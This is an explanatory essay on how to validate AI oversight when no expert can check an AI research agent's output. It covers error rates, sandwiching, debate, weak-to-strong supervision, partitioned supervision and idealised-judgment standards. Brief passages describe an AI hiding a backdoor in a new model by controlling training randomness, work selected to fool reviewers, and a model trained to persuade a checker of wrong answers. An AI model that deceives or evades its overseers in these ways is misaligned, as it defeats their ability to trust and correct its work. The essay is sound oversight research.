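# Validating AI oversight where no human expert can supply ground truth

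## What does it mean to validate an overseer?

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that studies how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot easily judge for themselves. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) compares two definitions of it. The older one, from 2016, is about training a system well with a limited amount of human attention. The newer one, from *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), is about supervising a system that may be better than its supervisors at most of the skills the task requires. Researchers have proposed a fair number of methods for the second problem, but Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case in which a leading AI company uses one in production. How to tell whether such a method works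 is therefore still an open question, and it matters most before anyone relies on the answer.

Suppose an AI research agent works for a month and submits a technical report of several hundred pages that combines mathematics, simulations and a large body of code. No specialist can check all of it, but somebody still has to accept or reject it. The overseer is the whole arrangement that does this: the people, the models that help them and the procedure they follow. The judge is the person or model within the overseer that gives the deciding verdict. The distinction matters because a careful judge can be part of a poor overseer, for instance when the procedure never shows the judge the faulty chapter.

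Something close to this happened in October 2026, when OpenAI announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework underlying modern physics, exists in the strict mathematical sense. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that OpenAI withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it, and that the committee wanted to be convinced the proof was correct before releasing it. Earlier that month, OpenAI had published 722 mathematical manuscripts at once. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the company withdrew three of them a day later over a sign error and revised 14 others.

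Part of the trouble there is the volume of AI output, which Bodkin and colleagues think threatens to overwhelm human review long before the content exceeds what experts can understand. Refereeing is labor-intensive. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a mathematics project, First Proof, that needed thirty expert referees for 39 submissions and would have to repeat the effort for every new AI system. More referees would solve a problem of volume, but they would not help with the research agent's report, because none of them would understand it well enough to judge it.

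*Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) argues that evaluation is fundamentally prediction. On this view, validating an overseer means giving grounds for predicting how often its verdicts will be right on reports it has not yet seen. The straightforward way is to collect reports with ground truth, meaning correct answers known independently of the overseer, and count how often the overseer agrees with it. This is direct validation if the reports are of the same kind that the overseer will face in use. If they are stand-ins chosen because their answers are known, they are surrogate tasks, and the validation depends on what Burden, following psychologists, calls external validity, the extent to which a conclusion holds outside the setting that produced it. In his example, a written intelligence test may work well on people but provide no information about a dog.

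### Two error rates and the number that users need

An overseer can err by accepting wrong outputs or by rejecting correct ones. Its detection rate is the share of wrong outputs it rejects, and its false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs it rejects. Neither rate means much without the other, since an overseer that rejects everything has a perfect detection rate but also rejects every correct output.

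Current AI checkers lean in that direction. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested 19 models on writing programs that check the work of AI agents. The checkers rejected between 79% and 96% of the invalid work, depending on the model, but they also failed to accept between 30% and 79% of the valid work, mostly by rejecting it outright. On one class of tasks the checkers from GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, let no attempted cheat through and accepted only 23% of the valid solutions. (Many papers count from the acceptance side instead. What *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) calls sensitivity, the fraction of correct answers that a verifier accepts, is simply 100% minus the false-alarm rate.)

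Someone who receives an accepted report wants to know something else: given that the overseer accepted it, how likely is it to be correct? This is the precision of acceptance, the share of accepted outputs that are correct. It depends on the two error rates and also on how much of the submitted work was correct in the first place. Write *p* for that share, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate. Then

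precision = *p*(1 − *f*) / [*p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)]

Take an imaginary overseer that catches 90% of wrong reports and wrongly rejects 10% of correct ones, and hand it 1,000 reports.

| Correct reports among the 1,000 | Correct reports accepted | Wrong reports accepted | Precision of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 810 | 10 | 99% |
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
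| 20 | 18 | 98 | 16% |

The overseer is equally good in every row of the table and only the work changes, yet an acceptance is nearly conclusive in the top row and probably mistaken in the bottom row.

Writing the formula in terms of odds shows that reducing missed errors helps more here than reducing false alarms. Each acceptance multiplies the odds that a report is correct by (1 − *f*)/(1 − *d*), which here is nine. Halving the false-alarm rate to 5% raises that multiplier only to 9.5, while halving the missed errors, for a detection rate of 95%, raises it to 18. With a detection rate of 99%, precision in the bottom row goes from 16% to about 65%. So where correct work is rare, an overseer needs a very high detection rate before people can put much trust in its approval.

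*HALLMARK* (2026) found the reverse of this effect in AI tools that look for invented references in scientific papers. In this case the invented references are rare, so the tools' alarms become less reliable. When 2% of references are invented, only about 16% of the best independent tool's alarms are correct.

Figures from mathematics give conflicting evidence about how rare correct work on hard research problems is. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes an exercise in which an AI system and then human experts went through 700 conjectures that a database listed as open. They counted 13 as addressed, eight of which already had solutions in the literature. The survey warns, rightly, against reading 13 in 700 as a success rate, because the 13 include both new solutions and ones found in the literature, and nobody had confirmed that all 700 problems were open. Adamczewski and Bloom ran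 a cleaner test. They gave five AI systems 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and required machine-checkable proofs. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, scored 3%, and the other four scored zero. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland, by contrast, expects most of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts to turn out correct or repairable, as Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports. But those manuscripts leave out thousands of other problems on which the model failed, which OpenAI did not publish.

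The share of correct work among submissions depends heavily on what the agent, or its developer, chooses to hold back, and knowing that share requires ground truth. So even if someone had measured an overseer's two error rates perfectly on other tasks, we could not work out from them how far to trust its acceptance of the research agent's report.

### Sandwiching

Sandwiching is a way to rehearse the problem while people who know the answers are still available. Ajeya Cotra proposed it under that name in 2021, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) traces the idea back to a 2019 essay by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell. Researchers pick a task at which a model is already more capable than typical people but less capable than experts, hence the name. The non-experts understand what the task is for and want it done well, but they lack some crucial skill or knowledge. They have to get reliable work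 out of the model without any help from the experts, including anything the experts have written. To do this, they may question the model, train it or set copies of it against each other.

The experts join only after the non-experts are satisfied. They score the result by comparing it with what the model does under their own careful supervision. If the non-experts were satisfied too soon, the researchers revise the oversight method and repeat the cycle. Bowman and colleagues borrow Cotra's example of people with no medical training trying to get a language model to give only sound medical advice, without consulting clinicians or medical texts. The aim is a method that works on the first attempt, so that the experts' score is eventually unnecessary.

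Bowman and colleagues ran the first such experiment in 2022, in a simplified form. The participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and an answer key replaced the experts. One task used MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, many of them specialised. The other used QuALITY, questions about short stories of some 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit, which was too short to read the story. Five people worked on each task and answered 100 questions in each condition. The researchers then dropped one person from each group of five, because both had beaten the model unaided and so did not count as non-experts.

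Without help, the remaining participants averaged 57% on the exam questions and 49% on the stories. The model alone scored 66% and 67% with the best prompting the researchers tried. People who could consult the model averaged 75% and 77%, and pooling their answers, weighted by confidence, raised the scores to 78% and 86%. Published estimates for experts were 90% and about 94%.

The model was a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant from 2022, so its scores are not evidence about today's systems. The experiment's design has lasted, and *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies it to people without programming skills who must specify a piece of software. The experiment also exposed a weakness that still matters. Access to the model raised participants' average confidence on the exam questions from 54% to 80%, and some of that confidence was misplaced. When the pooled vote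 reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time on the exam questions and 88% on the stories. An observer without the answer key would have seen only that four people had questioned the model at length and were almost certain of the result.

The experiment's participants also saw the correct answer after every question, so they never had to decide for themselves when their way of working had become reliable enough to use. Bowman and colleagues list this among their main limitations. Making that decision would be most of the difficulty in checking the research agent's report.

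### Debate and weak-to-strong supervision

Plain conversation was meant as a baseline, and two more ambitious methods recur in the literature. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes one of them, debate, in which two AI systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements, each trying to win, until a judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. If one recommends a holiday in Bali and the other objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, the first can reply that an expedited service takes two weeks, which narrows the dispute to a point the judge can settle. The method relies on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, honest argument should win even when the judge is much weaker than the debaters, and theorems support this under idealised conditions.

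Weak-to-strong supervision relies on the stronger model to outperform its supervisor, rather than making the supervisor stronger. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained a strong model on a weak model's error-prone labels to test whether it would learn the intended task or copy the mistakes. On language tasks, a GPT-4 model trained with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half of the gap between the supervisor's performance and its own performance when trained on correct labels.

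That last comparison needs correct labels, and so does any measurement of how often a debate judge picks the right side. Burns and colleagues say in a footnote that there will be no ground truth for tasks that superhuman models solve and humans cannot evaluate. They used ground truth in their experiments because it still exists today.

### When nobody can do the scoring

Sandwiching requires experts who can judge the answer, and the research agent's report has none. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) addresses an intermediate case, tasks beyond any single expert, where a specialist may be unable to name the right answer but can still rule out a wrong one. It derives an unbiased estimate of an AI system's performance from many such partial verdicts, without full ground truth. This helps as long as the specialists' fields together cover the task. It is less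 clear how much it helps when the flaw lies in how the parts of a report fit together, which none of the specialists can see.

Formal proof is a more powerful exception. Lean is a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. If someone can state a claim in Lean, then an accepted proof is a proof, as Adamczewski and Bloom put it, and no referee has to understand it. But according to Infobae, only about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's October release came with such a check. The check also covers only the formal statement, which need not match the document that people read. Hindustan Times reports that a team under Anders Hansen at Cambridge compared OpenAI's solution to another famous problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, with its Lean version. The team found that the two do not correspond, though Hansen thinks the Lean code probably does contain a solution.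 Lean also could not check the whole of a report that rests on simulations, measurements and judgments about what the evidence supports.

When no expert can supply ground truth, an overseer's verdict cannot be checked against a known answer. Some researchers argue that direct validation is then impossible in principle. The proposed substitutes are questions whose answers become known later, planted errors, consistency checks, agreement between independent methods, experiments in which weaker models stand in for people, extrapolation from smaller gaps in capability, mathematical guarantees, and safety cases that combine several of these into one argument.

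## Does the lack of an expert make direct validation impossible?

The argument that it does is short:

1. To validate an overseer's verdicts, someone has to compare them with a source of answers that is more reliable than the overseer.
2. When the work is beyond every expert, there is no such source.
3. So nobody can validate an overseer's verdicts on that work.

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, comes closest to stating the full problem. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he says that a good test of an oversight method needs real-world tasks that people cannot judge unaided but that have known answers. But real tasks that hard do not come with known answers, "so how are we going to evaluate?" In a later talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), he describes the problem as supervising yes-or-no judgments without the correct labels,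 and says this "seems, a priori, impossible".

Other researchers each assert one of the premises. *Truthful AI* (2021), a proposal for standards of honesty in AI systems, requires evaluators to understand any important topic at least as well as the systems they evaluate, which is close to premise 1. It predicts that people will eventually stop meeting this requirement if AI keeps improving. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr assert premise 2 in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), where they write that people would "necessarily be poor proxies for ground truth" in judging superhuman models.

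None of them accepts the conclusion. Leike answers his own remark by saying that the problem only looks impossible because it leaves out resources people have, such as other tasks they can supervise and help from AI systems. Fluri and his coauthors look for contradictions among a model's answers. The argument is therefore better read as a challenge than as anyone's settled view, and how much of it holds depends on how strictly we interpret the two premises.

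### Does the source have to be more reliable?

Premise 1 is too strong. Validation measures how often the overseer is right, and people can sometimes estimate that frequency from sources that are often wrong. The premise would hold if the aim were to check the overseer's judgment of one particular report, which requires the right answer for that report.

Suppose two annotators answer the same yes-or-no questions. Each is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right (81% of questions) or both are wrong (1%), so they agree on 82%. Conversely, if we see 82% agreement and know that the annotators are equally good, better than chance and independent in their mistakes, we can infer that each is 90% accurate without an answer key.

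In *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) developed a theory for estimating the accuracy of people and models from imperfect human annotations alone, without access to the correct labels. They report that some models already beat people at classifying sentiment and at judging whether one sentence follows from another.

Validation therefore needs a source whose errors people understand, even if that source is no better than the overseer. This requirement is weaker than needing an expert, but it is still hard to meet, because someone has to defend a claim about how the source goes wrong on work that nobody can grade. For example, if the same misleading wording fools two annotators, they agree more often and look more accurate than they are.

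### Four ways to be without an answer

Premise 2 treats all missing answers alike. An overseer's users may lack an answer for at least four reasons, and a long technical report is likely to involve all of them.

*The answer exists but nobody knows it yet.* The research agent's report might predict the result of a measurement that a laboratory will make next year. Once the result is in, anyone can score the overseer's verdict on that prediction, so the lack of an expert rules out direct validation only until then. For some claims, that will be too late to be useful.

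*Experts can check parts of the work.* A statistician can check whether the overseer judged the data analysis correctly, and a programmer can do the same for the simulation code. The argument that direct validation is impossible then applies only to how the parts fit together, such as whether the simulation makes the same assumptions as a proof elsewhere in the work.

*Checking is possible but costs too much.* When an AI produces a large volume of output, checking all of it against a more reliable source is too expensive, but validation requires checking only a random sample. Suppose a laboratory picks 59 accepted reports at random and pays for a complete and trustworthy check of each. If all 59 are correct, the laboratory can say with 95% confidence that at least 95% of accepted reports are correct, because a lower share would produce 59 correct reports out of 59 less than 5% of the time.

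This is direct validation, and it estimates the precision of acceptance without requiring anyone to know what share of the submitted work was correct. It would be expensive, as the refereeing for First Proof was, but that does not make it impossible. Direct validation can also cause harm. Leike gives the example of asking whether an agent's course of action hurt anyone, which he would not want to find out by letting the agent go ahead.

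*There is no fact apart from judgment.* The report may recommend one line of research as the most promising, or call a risk acceptable. It is unclear what a "more reliable source" would be reliable about until someone defines a correct verdict, for instance as the one people would reach with unlimited time and help. Without that definition, neither the argument nor validation can really begin.

The argument that direct validation is impossible without an expert applies only to questions whose answers can't feasibly be checked, whole or in parts, and won't become known in time. An example would be a report's central claim about how a new kind of AI system would behave in a situation that nobody can safely create. This class is much smaller than "work that no expert fully understands".

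### Is checking easier than producing?

The amount of work that experts can't check may be smaller still, because someone who could never have written the report might still be able to tell whether it is right. If that is generally true, experts will remain reliable checkers for a while after AI systems overtake them as authors, and premise 2 fails for much of the work that seemed out of reach.

Leike defends this view in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), summarizing it as “evaluation is easier than generation.” His formal example is NP, roughly the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems cannot be solved quickly. Leike thinks the principle extends much further. For example, spectators can tell who is winning a match they could not play, and buyers can compare smartphones they could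 not build.

His evidence from research comes from NeurIPS, a machine learning conference that once had separate committees review the same papers. He estimates that writing a paper takes upwards of 1,000 hours and reviewing it about 12 in total. Yet the committees agreed on 77% of accept-or-reject decisions.

The agreement between committees is weaker evidence than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would already agree on 62.5% of them. Agreement also shows only that the committees respond to the same features of a paper, which may or may not include its correctness. Leike limits his claim to the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS, and the figures don't support much more than that.

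In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, rejects the general principle that solutions are easy to check. He attributes this view to Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of debate. Wentworth says that if he thoroughly researched a random object in his house, he would usually find a flaw that he had not noticed and would have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have little reason to fix such flaws because buyers do not know what to look for. He expects the same problem when people delegate research to AI.

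One reader replied to him that buyers do not need the best refrigerator, only one that improves their lives. That is a fair defence of delegation, but it helps less with validation, where the overseer has to find the hidden defects.

The formal example is limited too, because NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. As the forum post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* points out, it therefore cannot show that checking is easy in general. The post's counterexample is the task of writing a computer program that eventually stops. Writing one is trivial, but no method can determine for every possible program whether it stops.

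A reader gives an example in the discussion of that post. Anyone can multiply two large prime numbers, but someone who sees only the product must find its factors to confirm that there are exactly two primes, which is very hard. The check becomes easy if the person who made the number also hands over the two primes. How hard it is to check an answer therefore depends on what comes with it, and an overseer can insist on getting more. Several readers reply that an overseer who cannot tell whether a program stops should send it back and ask for one where they can tell.

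There is some evidence that AI developers can train models to meet such a demand. Leike describes an experiment at OpenAI that used grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. One model learned to convince a small checking model of correct solutions, while another tried to convince it of wrong ones. As training went on, people given 45 seconds per solution got better at telling right from wrong. When the researchers trained a model only to be correct, people got worse at judging its solutions. However, the more checkable model was much less capable than it could otherwise have been, and the problems were far easier than anything in a research report.

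#### Finding a flaw and ruling out flaws

The two sides of this dispute are partly talking about different tasks. Readers of the forum post largely agree that a flaw is easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out. Establishing that there are no flaws is much harder. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write but is quick to check for whether it works. Checking that it has no security holes takes longer, and Wentworth doubts that even formal tools could rule them out in a large piece of code he had bought from a contractor.

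An overseer needs some assurance that a report has no serious flaws before accepting it. An AI assistant that points out flaws raises the detection rate, because people can confirm what it finds. But when the assistant reports no flaws, that is informative only if we know how often it misses them, and measuring that is the same validation problem.

Leike reports that he and his colleagues tested such help by training a model to point out bugs, then asking people to judge whether programs written by a model were correct. The researchers knew the answers from test cases, and the participants were not allowed to run the code. People with the assistant were more accurate on average, but the difference was small enough that it could have been noise. Leike called the result "a resounding 'maybe'". The models dated from 2024 or earlier, so a better assistant might well produce a clearer effect today.

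Checking also gets harder when the work comes from a process that rewards looking good. A reader of *A minimal viable product for alignment*, another of Leike's proposals, objected that selecting research that looks promising to human reviewers also selects research that fools them. Leike makes an exception for work that an adversary has designed to mislead. In his example, an AI system hides a backdoor in a new model by controlling only the randomness used in training, and a reviewer who does not know this is possible approves the code. He also thinks that if reviewers are not allowed to run suspicious code, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding the flaw.

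#### From proofs to open-ended research

Proofs are the clearest case for Leike's side because everything needed to check a proof is in the proof. A computer can check a proof written in Lean, however hard it was to find. Empirical results are often harder to check. Wentworth's example is a biology paper about inflammation during skull surgery. A reader can look for suspicious statistics or clumsily invented data, but the paper doesn't contain enough information to show whether its result is right, so someone would have to repeat the experiment to find out. Checking an empirical result properly therefore often takes about as much work as producing it.

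Research that combines many such results with judgments about what they mean is even harder. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of failures in autonomous AI systems, notes that supervising an AI system's reasoning step by step has worked best in mathematics, where each step has a checkable answer, and that open-ended work often lacks such answers. Bowkis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, say it is unclear whether existing oversight proposals work at all for such loosely defined research tasks, where nobody may be able to measure how well an agent's training carries over.

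So the principle means direct validation is still possible for the formal parts of the research agent's report and probably for some of the code. It gives much less reason for confidence in the report's overall conclusion.

### Estimating accuracy from what specialists can rule out

*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* estimates accuracy from the answers experts rule out when they can check only parts of the work. For example, each question in a diagnostic set might have four options from four different medical specialties.

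For each question, the researchers choose one specialist at random and ask only whether the answer lies in that specialist's field. A "yes" identifies the correct answer, and a "no" rules out one wrong option. Because the choice is random, each wrong option is equally likely to be ruled out.

Now compare the exclusions with the answers of an AI model whose accuracy is *A*, on questions with *K* options. When the model is right, it never picks the excluded option. When it is wrong, it has picked one of the *K* − 1 wrong options, and the chance that this happens to be the excluded one is 1/(*K* − 1). So the rate *r* at which the model picks excluded options is

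*r* = (1 − *A*) / (*K* − 1)

and therefore

*A* = 1 − (*K* − 1) × *r*

If there are four options and the model picks the excluded one 5% of the time, its accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.05, or 85%. Counting every other answer as correct would give 95%, which is too high because those answers include two thirds of the model's wrong ones.

The estimate is correct on average, but an exclusion carries less information than a full answer. To match the precision of *n* full answers, researchers need (1 + (*K* − 2)/*A*) × *n* exclusions. In the example, matching the precision of 100 full answers takes about 335 exclusions. With 16 options and a model that is right only 20% of the time, it takes 7,100.

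The paper tests this on standard multiple-choice exams, using small OpenAI models. In the table, the reference is the model's accuracy on all questions, scored with the answer key. The next column uses 300 exclusions (120 for GPQA, a small set of graduate-level science questions). The last column combines exclusions with some full answers, giving more weight to whichever is more precise. Figures in brackets are standard deviations across three runs.

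| Exam | Reference | Exclusions alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (mixed subjects) | 78.0% | 77.0% (12.5) | 78.0% (1.6) |
| MedQA (medicine) | 92.7% | 92.7% (1.5) | 91.9% (1.1) |
| GPQA (science) | 59.5% | 59.2% (3.8) | 65.1% (1.4) |
| MATH (mathematics) | 44.2% | 48.4% (10.8) | 44.9% (3.8) |
| MATH, with written reasoning | 83.9% | 80.4% (2.8) | 83.9% (0.8) |

The averages are close to the reference, as the theory predicts, but on two of the exams a single run could easily be off by ten points. The method did worst on a small set of Japanese financial reports that the model had to sort into 16 industries. Exclusions alone put the model's accuracy at 11%, with a typical error of 16 points within a run, while full answers put it at 19%. Another experiment used exclusions as the signal for an automatic search for better AI agents, and the agents it found outperformed hand-designed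 ones.

No specialists took part in these experiments. The researchers generated the exclusions from the answer keys, so the experiments confirm the statistics but don't show whether real specialists would behave as the formula requires.

The formula relies on two strong assumptions about the specialists. First, they must be right when they rule out an option. If they wrongly reject the correct answer one time in ten, the model in the example appears to be about 77% accurate when it is really 85% accurate. Second, they must be equally willing to rule out every wrong option. Suppose all the model's mistakes fall on one tempting option, and the specialist for that option is never sure enough to exclude it. Then the model never picks an excluded option, and the formula gives an accuracy of 100%. This second error is more worrying because it overstates the model's accuracy on the questions where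 a wrong answer is most convincing.

Exclusions don't make it easier to score an overseer's accept-or-reject verdicts directly, because ruling out one of two options amounts to naming the other. But we can estimate the precision of its acceptances by applying the formula to only those of the agent's answers that it accepted. This requires the agent's output to be a choice among fixed options. The paper suggests that some open-ended problems can be put in that form, as when engineers trace a fault by each confirming that it does not come from their own component, but it acknowledges that others cannot.

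The method also requires more expert knowledge than "no single expert can answer" suggests. If every specialist can reliably say whether the answer lies in their own field, asking all of them would reveal it. The experts as a group are the more reliable source that, according to premise 2, is missing, and the estimator reduces how much they need to be consulted. If no specialist can tell whether the answer lies in their field, there are no exclusions to count.

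## What counts as correct when no fact can be checked?

The research agent's report recommends one line of research as the most promising and describes the remaining risk as acceptable. Nobody can look up whether either statement is right. One proposal is to define the right answer as idealised judgment, the verdict people would reach with unlimited time, information and help. An overseer would then be correct when its verdict matches that one.

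In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) think a hard question still has a right answer when people answer it wrongly because they are biased, lack expertise or cannot do the necessary computation. On their account, the right answer is the one a person would give if they had all the world's knowledge, could think for as long as they liked, and had each of their biases pointed out in a way that helped them avoid it.

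Philosophers had similar ideas much earlier. In 1952 Roderick Firth proposed an ideal observer theory, in which calling an act right means that an imaginary observer would react to it in a certain way. The observer knows and can vividly imagine every non-moral fact, and has no personal stake. Irving and Askell call their standard reflective equilibrium, a term the philosopher John Rawls made famous, but he meant something more modest by it. For Rawls, people compare their general principles with their judgments about particular cases and revise whichever they are less willing to keep, until the two fit.

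The difference matters for validation because nobody can consult Firth's observer, while a committee could start on Rawls's procedure. But the committee's conclusions may depend on the convictions its members started with.

### Extrapolated volition and copies of Hugh

In AI safety, an early version of the idea is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which proposes that a superintelligent AI should do roughly what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up farther together. In the simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. It is easy to tell that Fred would want box B if he knew this, and he would agree as soon as he looked inside.

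If Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, it is much harder to say what code he would want a superintelligent AI to have. He would need years of education first, and Yudkowsky expects that Fred would write different AIs in different possible futures.

Yudkowsky uses "distance" to mean how difficult it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. They would readily agree with a wish at a short distance but find one at a long distance incomprehensible. This makes it hard to use idealised judgment as an answer key. If the idealised verdict on the research agent's report were a long distance from present opinion, people could read it and still be unable to recognise it as correct.

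In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Paul Christiano (2012) tried to define the ideal more precisely. "Indirect normativity" is Nick Bostrom's term for specifying an AI's values indirectly, for instance as what someone would value under ideal conditions. Christiano wanted a definition exact enough that a computer could in principle work out the answer, given an enormous amount of time. He thought his was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results, though he did not think it solved the problem of controlling AI.

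*Implementing our considered judgment* gives another of his definitions, which is closer to ordinary work. A person has a few days to answer a question, using reasoning, programming, experiments and conversation. They can also ask an oracle any further question, and it answers with the person's own considered judgment about it. To estimate how long a flight will take, for example, they could ask the oracle about the weather, the crew and congestion at the destination.

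In 2016 Christiano named this idea HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". In it, a man called Hugh has a machine that answers each question exactly as he would with the machine's help. Hugh is in effect consulting a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. If Hugh had to judge the research agent's report, he might ask one copy whether the simulation code matches the model in the text, and another whether the proof's assumptions hold in the simulation. Those copies could pass smaller questions to further copies.

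HCH is more definite than "unlimited time" because every step is something a person today could do. For the same reason, it's a lower standard. The copies give Hugh much more working time, but they all have his blind spots. Christiano said that HCH had plenty of problems, but that he knew of no better way to specify a person's "enlightened judgment" precisely. He was also unsure whether such a system could be highly capable and still reflect Hugh's judgment, since a more guarded Hugh would get less done.

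### The process M

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) applies a standard of this kind to an AI much like the research agent. The imagined agent works in a sealed data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, does work that would take people one to two weeks, and sends back something like a research paper. Its developers train it through debate. They cannot compare all its answers with ground truth, so they compare the debate procedure with a hypothetical process, called M, that they expect to produce correct answers.

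M starts with a question and considers every possible argument for an answer, every counterargument, every reply to each counterargument, and so on, until each branch ends in a small claim that a judge rules on. The judge can be a person or a model that simulates one. Theorems about debate put a human-judgment oracle in this role. A debate follows only one of these branches. The hope is that skilled debaters foresee how the other branches would go and choose their arguments accordingly, much as a single game of Go between strong players is evidence of which moves were best.

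Nobody can run M, because a judge would have to assess every branch, whereas a debate of the same depth needs only one ruling. With ten possible moves at each of ten stages, there would be ten billion branches. A judge who spent five minutes on each would need about 95,000 years without a break.

This also means researchers can't score a debate by looking up what M would have said. Buhl and colleagues want a mathematical proof that the debate reproduces M's answers, or at least those of a slightly altered version of M. But such a proof would not show that M's answers are true, which is a separate hypothesis about how people arrive at the truth.

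Buhl and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that hypothesis. One is that some knowledge comes only from having seen many examples, and it may be lost when put into a chain of arguments. They think this is especially plausible in AI research, where good taste in choosing projects can be hard to defend step by step.

M could also support a false claim, which is more worrying. Suppose the research agent argues that its method is "robust". In one branch, the word means that the results survive small changes in the data, while in another it means that the method works on new models. Each judge may rule correctly on their own small claim without seeing that the meaning has changed. Some debate procedures let a debater challenge inconsistencies like this, but the one Buhl and colleagues use as an example does not.

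M also depends on the quality of its judges. Random mistakes should average out during training, but a bias shared by all the judges will not. Buhl and colleagues expect getting good human judgments to be one of the hardest parts of their argument.

### Facts about methods and judgments about risk

Buhl and colleagues limit their agent to conceptual and empirical questions about AI research and exclude those that involve value judgments. One of their sample questions is how a program that lets a model operate a computer should store context for later use. They think moral and emotional biases matter less for such questions, although reasoning errors will remain.

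The restriction also changes what idealised judgment is for. Suppose the research agent claims that a training method makes models less likely to conceal their mistakes. Whether it does is a fact that doesn't depend on what anyone concludes, so idealised judgment is evidence about that fact and could be wrong.

Suppose the agent says that a 1% chance of a certain failure is acceptable. If the correct answer is simply whatever people would conclude under ideal conditions, that conclusion cannot be wrong. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of Yudkowsky's proposal, takes this view of morality in general, holding that when we ask what is right, we are asking what an idealised version of ourselves would want. Someone who believes in moral facts independent of human judgment would disagree. Irving and Askell leave that dispute open and say only that such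 facts are not yet available as a target for training AI.

The main worry with the question about the training method is that idealised judges might share a mistake, while with the question about acceptable risk it is that there might be no single verdict for them to reach. Many claims raise both worries. For example, someone who calls a line of research "the most promising" is partly predicting what it will produce and partly judging what is worth having.

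### Might idealised judges disagree?

Two committees with the same information and unlimited time might consider a risky experiment in different orders, one starting with the harm it might do and the other with the harm its results might prevent. As they revise their principles to fit their judgments, each could reach a consistent position that the other rejects. The description of ideal conditions does not specify which order is right.

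Irving and Askell say it is unclear whether reflective equilibrium is well defined for humans, and they quote the economist Robert Sugden's remark that a person is not a perfectly rational being inside an error-prone shell. If he is right, removing someone's errors may not reveal any settled views. Irving and Askell expect individuals and cultures to disagree about what is good even after ideal reflection. The correct answer may also sometimes depend on the community. For example, a person who receives money in a trust game may be expected to return at least half of it in one community but not in another.

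One reply is to use idealised judgment only where it converges. Under Yudkowsky's definition, the AI acts on wishes that fit together and leaves options open where they diverge. He also requires less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Irving and Askell likewise think that when the answer to a question depends on a disagreement between people, an AI can usually wait or hand the question back for more deliberation. An overseer could similarly decline to accept any claim on which judges remain divided after careful reflection.

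This reply is sound, but it limits an overseer's two error rates to claims that have a settled answer, because no output counts as wrong where judges never converge. Users would also need to know how much of the report has no settled answer, since that part might include the recommendation they care about most.

According to Arbital, if verdicts diverge almost everywhere, someone has probably picked a silly way of extrapolating what people want. It is no surprise if people disagree about pizza toppings, but a procedure that found no agreement even on not wanting to be destroyed by a runaway AI would be suspect. The article also warns that if a project had to try a dozen definitions before one gave acceptable results, the one that passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden. Similarly, oversight researchers who keep adjusting the rules of deliberation until the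 judges agree have selected for agreement, so they can't treat it as evidence that the judges are right.

It therefore helps to agree on the procedure before anyone knows its result. Arbital compares this to two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron but agree to settle the matter by experiment. People who disagree about acceptable risks might similarly agree on a way of deliberating. That would give them a fair way to settle a dispute about values, though it would not make a false claim about a training method true.

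### Might they all be wrong?

Whether idealised judges can be wrong depends on what "unlimited information" includes. If it includes the fact in question, they can't be wrong about it, but then the definition only restates that the correct answer is the true one. The definition is more useful if the information is limited to what people could find out by reasoning and experiment, but then the judges can all be wrong together. HCH and M are both of this second kind. If every judge has learned the same mistaken theory of how training shapes a model, a larger tree of arguments may only lead them to apply the mistake more thoroughly.

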